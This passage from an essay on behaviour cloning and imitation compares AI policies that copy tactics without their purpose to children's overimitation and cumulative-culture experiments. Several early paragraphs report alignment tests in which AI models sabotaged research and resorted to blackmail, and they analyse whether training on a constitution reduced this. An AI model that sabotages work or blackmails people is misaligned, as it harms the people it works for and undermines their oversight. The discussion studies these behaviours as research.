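A model can copy the stated reason for building a wall just as it copies the wall. Suppose the experts in the snow games write "the enemy is attacking on foot, so I need a wall". The sentence appears in every snow game and in no other, so a model can learn to write it whenever there is snow. If aircraft appeared over a snowy base, the model would write that the enemy was on foot and build the wall. Kshirsagar's chess model did something similar when it announced checkmates that weren't there.

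The written reason has to depend on the situation, and the action has to depend on the reason. One can test each part by intervention:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_1&=P(\text{writes “on foot”}\mid do(\text{foot}))-P(\text{writes “on foot”}\mid do(\text{air}))\\
\Delta_2&=P(\text{wall}\mid do(\text{reason “on foot”}))-P(\text{wall}\mid do(\text{reason “by air”}))
\end{aligned}$$

The ground stays snowy. For Δ₂, the tester replaces the model's written reason and leaves the game unchanged. If the attack affects the decision only through the written reason, the score for purpose from the StarCraft tests is the product Δ₁Δ₂. A model that always follows its written reason but chooses that reason based on the snow has a Δ₂ near 1 and a Δ₁ of 0, so its score is 0. A model that writes the right reason but doesn't act on it also scores 0.

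The tests of Claude measured only the final action, but the improvement carried over from giving advice to acting alone, which would be surprising if the model had learned only phrases. Other results suggest that its understanding is incomplete. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much less often when the prompt called it Claude than when it had another name, although the reasons against sabotage don't depend on the name.

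Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were aimed at blackmail. They knew that a model might recite the constitution without acting on it, but found that models that recalled the text better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better on the blackmail test. They took this as a sign that the models had absorbed some of the content. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved recall and behaviour separately. They also report that reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the answers to open-ended questions.

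Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A model that could give the constitution's view only when the question mentioned Claude would be using the name as a cue.

Explanations may help partly for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *Regularization Through Reasoning* replaced each explanation with random words taken from the explanations in the dataset. Models trained on these words still predicted ratings better than models trained on ratings alone. Random dictionary words gave little or no consistent benefit, and real explanations worked best. The paper suggests that the extra words act as noise that keeps the model from fitting the training ratings too closely.

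A similar control would help to interpret the fall from 15% to 3% in Claude's misbehaviour. It would keep every right action in the training examples but swap the reasoning between dilemmas, as Valmeekam and colleagues did with their maze traces. If misbehaviour still fell to 3%, the improvement would have come from reading about ethics in general, not from learning why a particular action was right. If it stayed near 15%, the improvement would have depended on pairing each action with the reasons for it.

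## When is copying without understanding good enough?

Explaining the reasons for a tactic takes work, and people often manage without them. Someone who follows a recipe rarely knows what every step does, but the dish usually turns out fine. Psychologists have studied how much people copy without understanding by showing them steps that do nothing.

### Children who copy useless steps

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, gave 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four a box with a reward inside. A person first pushed a tool into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front and pulled out the reward with the same tool. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was transparent, so anyone could see that the first step achieved nothing. The table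 shows the median share of tool insertions that went into the top hole.

| | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees dropped the step once they could see it was useless, and those that began with the transparent box mostly left it out afterwards. The children kept it throughout, even though the experimenter left the room while they worked. Each row covers only six chimpanzees or eight children, but the difference between the species is very large.

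In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to stop children from copying useless actions. They trained three- to five-year-olds on familiar containers, such as a jar that the experimenter tapped with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for spotting the "silly" action. The children then watched him get a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, and still copied his useless actions. Children who had to open the object without a demonstration seldom used the parts involved in those actions. In another experiment, he warned 29 children that he might do something silly and told them to leave it out. This made no significant difference, though with about 15 children per object, a moderate drop in copying could have gone unnoticed.

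Lyons and colleagues conclude that children treat an adult's deliberate actions as information about how an object works. A child who sees an adult pull out a bolt comes to believe that the bolt matters, so telling the child to skip unnecessary steps doesn't help. To test this idea, the researchers built an object in two halves and performed a useless action on one half and a useful action on the other. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless action. Without the connector, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. If children copied simply because they enjoyed it, removing the connector should have made no difference.

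The rival explanation is that children copy to belong, or because they think they have learned a rule about how people do things. *‘Over-imitation’*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviews 54 studies, several of which are hard to explain by a mistaken belief about causes. Children copied useless actions that came after the goal had already been reached, and they protested when a puppet left out a useless step. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, children who copied an unnecessary action rated it as sillier than non-copiers did.

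But a wish to please can't fully explain the copying either. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high levels of such copying in children and adults who didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. The studies also contradict each other. Children in the study by Lyons and colleagues mostly kept copying after hearing that the study was over, while children of similar ages in a later study switched to the efficient method. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, argue that methods vary too much for broad conclusions. Under the usual scoring, for instance, a child who taps the box once gets the same mark as one who taps it five times.

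Both explanations are probably right in different situations. Hoehl and colleagues report that children copied a useless step less often when it made the experimenter lose something valuable, and rarely when they had already learned the efficient method. A child who copies to fit in has a purpose other than getting the turtle. A cloned policy has no beliefs about the box and no wish to belong. It copies the useless step because its loss counts all of the expert's actions equally.

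### Better wheels without better theories

Derex's encyclopedia entry "Cumulative Culture" (2026) defines the term as the improvement of cultural traits through innovations that accumulate across individuals and generations. This process can produce things that no single person could invent. An experiment in Lille, reported in 2019, tested whether it requires anyone to understand the thing being improved.

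Fourteen chains of five students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and each weight could sit in 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible wheels. Each student had five tries, so a chain could test at most 25 wheels. Every student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds.

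The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth students' 145.7, against a possible maximum of about 154. Afterwards, each student judged which wheel was faster in each of ten pairs. The first students scored 4.60 on average and the fifth 4.47, so understanding, by this measure, had not improved along with the wheels.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Wheel speeds rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding scores again barely changed. A wheel's speed depends on how close its weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass starts. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those whose theory covered only one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, perhaps because they built only wheels that followed the theory. Later, *Social learning preserves both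 useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) found that inherited theories, accurate or not, narrowed the search for alternatives.

A chain of students can improve a wheel without understanding it by keeping what works. If each try has a one-in-five chance of beating the inherited wheel, a student with five tries has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding a better one to pass on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough. This resembles success conditioning, except that every student adds new attempts, so the chain can find wheels nobody had built before.

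*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by another team, in Lyon, objects that the test of understanding offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was never correct. Students who expected all three answers to be equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time, limiting their scores to about 6.7 out of 10. When the team repeated part of the experiment with tests that left this option out, understanding rose along with speed.

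Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the comparison test had no clear relation to wheel speed, but the written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues consider the original test flawed because students practised building wheels but were then tested on comparing them, which is a different skill.

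These objections weaken the claim that understanding stayed the same. But the theories written in Gothenburg don't clearly show understanding either, since each participant after the first had read a predecessor's theory and could repeat the good parts. Where understanding did rise with speed, handling better wheels may have improved understanding, rather than the other way around. The evidence still supports the more modest conclusion that a chain of participants can improve a device while only partly understanding how it works. Some understanding probably helped, because the Lille students tended to try sensible positions for the weights.

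### Keeping a step that nobody can explain

If useful practices can accumulate without anyone knowing why they work, a learner who drops every unexplained step will lose some of them. Let *p* be the chance that a step matters, *L* the loss from leaving it out if it does, and *c* the cost of doing it. Copying the step is worthwhile if

$$pL>c$$

Suppose an apprentice bow maker can't see the point of a step that takes an hour, and a broken bow wastes 100 hours of work. The apprentice should keep the step if there is more than a 1% chance that skipping it would break the bow. Testing this by making a bow without the step could waste those 100 hours, and one unbroken bow would be only weak evidence that the step is unnecessary.

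With the puzzle box, leaving out a step to test whether it matters takes a few seconds and gives an immediate result, so testing is better than copying. The children's copying is wasteful there, but it may follow from a rule that works well elsewhere, because most of what adults do deliberately has a purpose.

The argument also depends on bad steps disappearing over time. According to *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, people who copy the solution with the highest payoff filter out poor solutions when payoffs are immediate and accurate, but improve more slowly when payoffs are noisy or delayed. AlphaStar's reward was both noisy and delayed. Cloning keeps a step about as often as the experts performed it, whatever *p*, *L* and *c* are, so it doesn't filter out bad steps at all.

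### Playing better than every teacher

A model that imitates people can still outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict moves in recorded chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They prove that low-temperature sampling, which favors the model's most probable moves, can produce this result.

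The temperature T controls how strongly a model favours its most likely moves:

$$\pi_T(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^{1/T}}{\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)^{1/T}}$$

At a sampling temperature of 1, a well-trained model plays each move as often as the players it learned from did. In any one position, it does as well as their average, so it can't beat the best of them. As the temperature approaches 0, it always plays the most common move, which is equivalent to a vote among the players.

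In a made-up position, 40% of players find the good move. The other 60% might spread their mistakes evenly over six bad moves, so that 10% of players choose each one, or they might all fall for the same trap.

| Temperature | Good move, scattered mistakes | Good move, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A policy that chooses the players' most common move can outplay all of them when their mistakes are scattered, because no single bad move is as common as the good one. Even the best player makes some careless mistakes that most of the others don't. When players share a mistake, the policy copies it. More games by similar players would make the count of each move more precise, but the mistake would still be the most common move.

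Always taking the most common action can fail badly. The car that waits for its own brake light would never start to brake. Voting would stop the bad sacrifices by the learner that gave up its queen because it couldn't see what the masters saw, but it would also stop the good ones.

A vote among players can't produce a move that none of them plays, whereas a chain of wheel builders can discover a new wheel. Copying many people also doesn't guarantee doing better than they do. The cloned AlphaStar was rated above 84% of players, but the players it copied were in the top 22%, so its rating was within their range.

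### Where copying stops being enough

The expected loss from relying on a copy is

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\,\varepsilon(s)\,c(s)$$

where ρ is how often the copy meets situation *s*, ε is the chance that it acts wrongly there, and *c* is what the mistake costs. Copying is good enough when this sum is small, whether or not the copy understands anything.

Copying without understanding does less harm where conditions stay the same. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes chains of people who passed on messages about fishing. In a stable environment, they mostly told their successors which bait to use. In a changing one, more of them described which fish to aim for, which stayed useful when the right bait changed. Many people in the changing environment still recommended a bait, which probably misled the next person, and only the chains in the stable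 environment improved over six generations. People in a stable environment could copy the tactic (the bait) without learning how it was connected to its purpose (the fish). Similarly, the robot policy π0.5 copes with reworded instructions much better than with new goals.

Even in a stable environment, copying isn't good enough if the demonstrations miss part of that environment. A few demonstrations were enough for most of Spencer and colleagues' control tasks, but the Mario program couldn't learn to get away from an obstacle, however many demonstrations it was given.

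When mistakes are serious, a learner has good reason to copy an expert instead of experimenting, but also to check the copy more carefully before relying on it. In the wheel experiment, a bad design used up one of five tries, so a student could copy a poor wheel, see it roll slowly and change it. A cloned driving policy that brakes late may cause a crash before anyone can correct it.

Copying without understanding is riskier against an adversary, because the adversary can choose the situations the policy faces. Suppose a policy plays correctly in 99.9% of situations, and a mistake in any other situation loses the game. If an ordinary game contains one critical situation, drawn at random, the policy loses one game in 1,000 this way. An opponent who can steer every game into the remaining 0.1% wins them all. KataGo wasn't a copy of human players, but its losses to a program that amateurs can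 beat show how much this can matter. A copy that faces such an opponent needs to handle rare situations correctly, and a good average score is little evidence that it does.

A mistake does more harm when the steps of a tactic depend on one another. If a policy copies each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time and each step is useful by itself, it keeps about 95% of the benefit. If the tactic works only when all ten are right and the errors are independent, it works about 60% of the time. Hoehl and colleagues describe an extreme human case, the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members built wooden planes and radio stations in the hope that their ancestors would send them the goods that Europeans received. The copies could not bring anything without the system of production behind real planes and radios, which the islanders had never seen.

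Voting can make incomplete tactics more likely. Suppose players close a ramp in three equally common ways, and each of the three buildings can go to the left or right of its usual place.

| | First building | Second building | Third building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout A | Left | Left | Right |
| Layout B | Left | Right | Left |
| Layout C | Right | Left | Left |
| Most common position | Left | Left | Left |

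Every player in this example builds a complete wall. A policy that chooses the most common position for each building separately produces a layout that no player used, and that layout may have a gap. A policy that considers the buildings already placed avoids this, because after two on the left, the only layout it has seen puts the third on the right.
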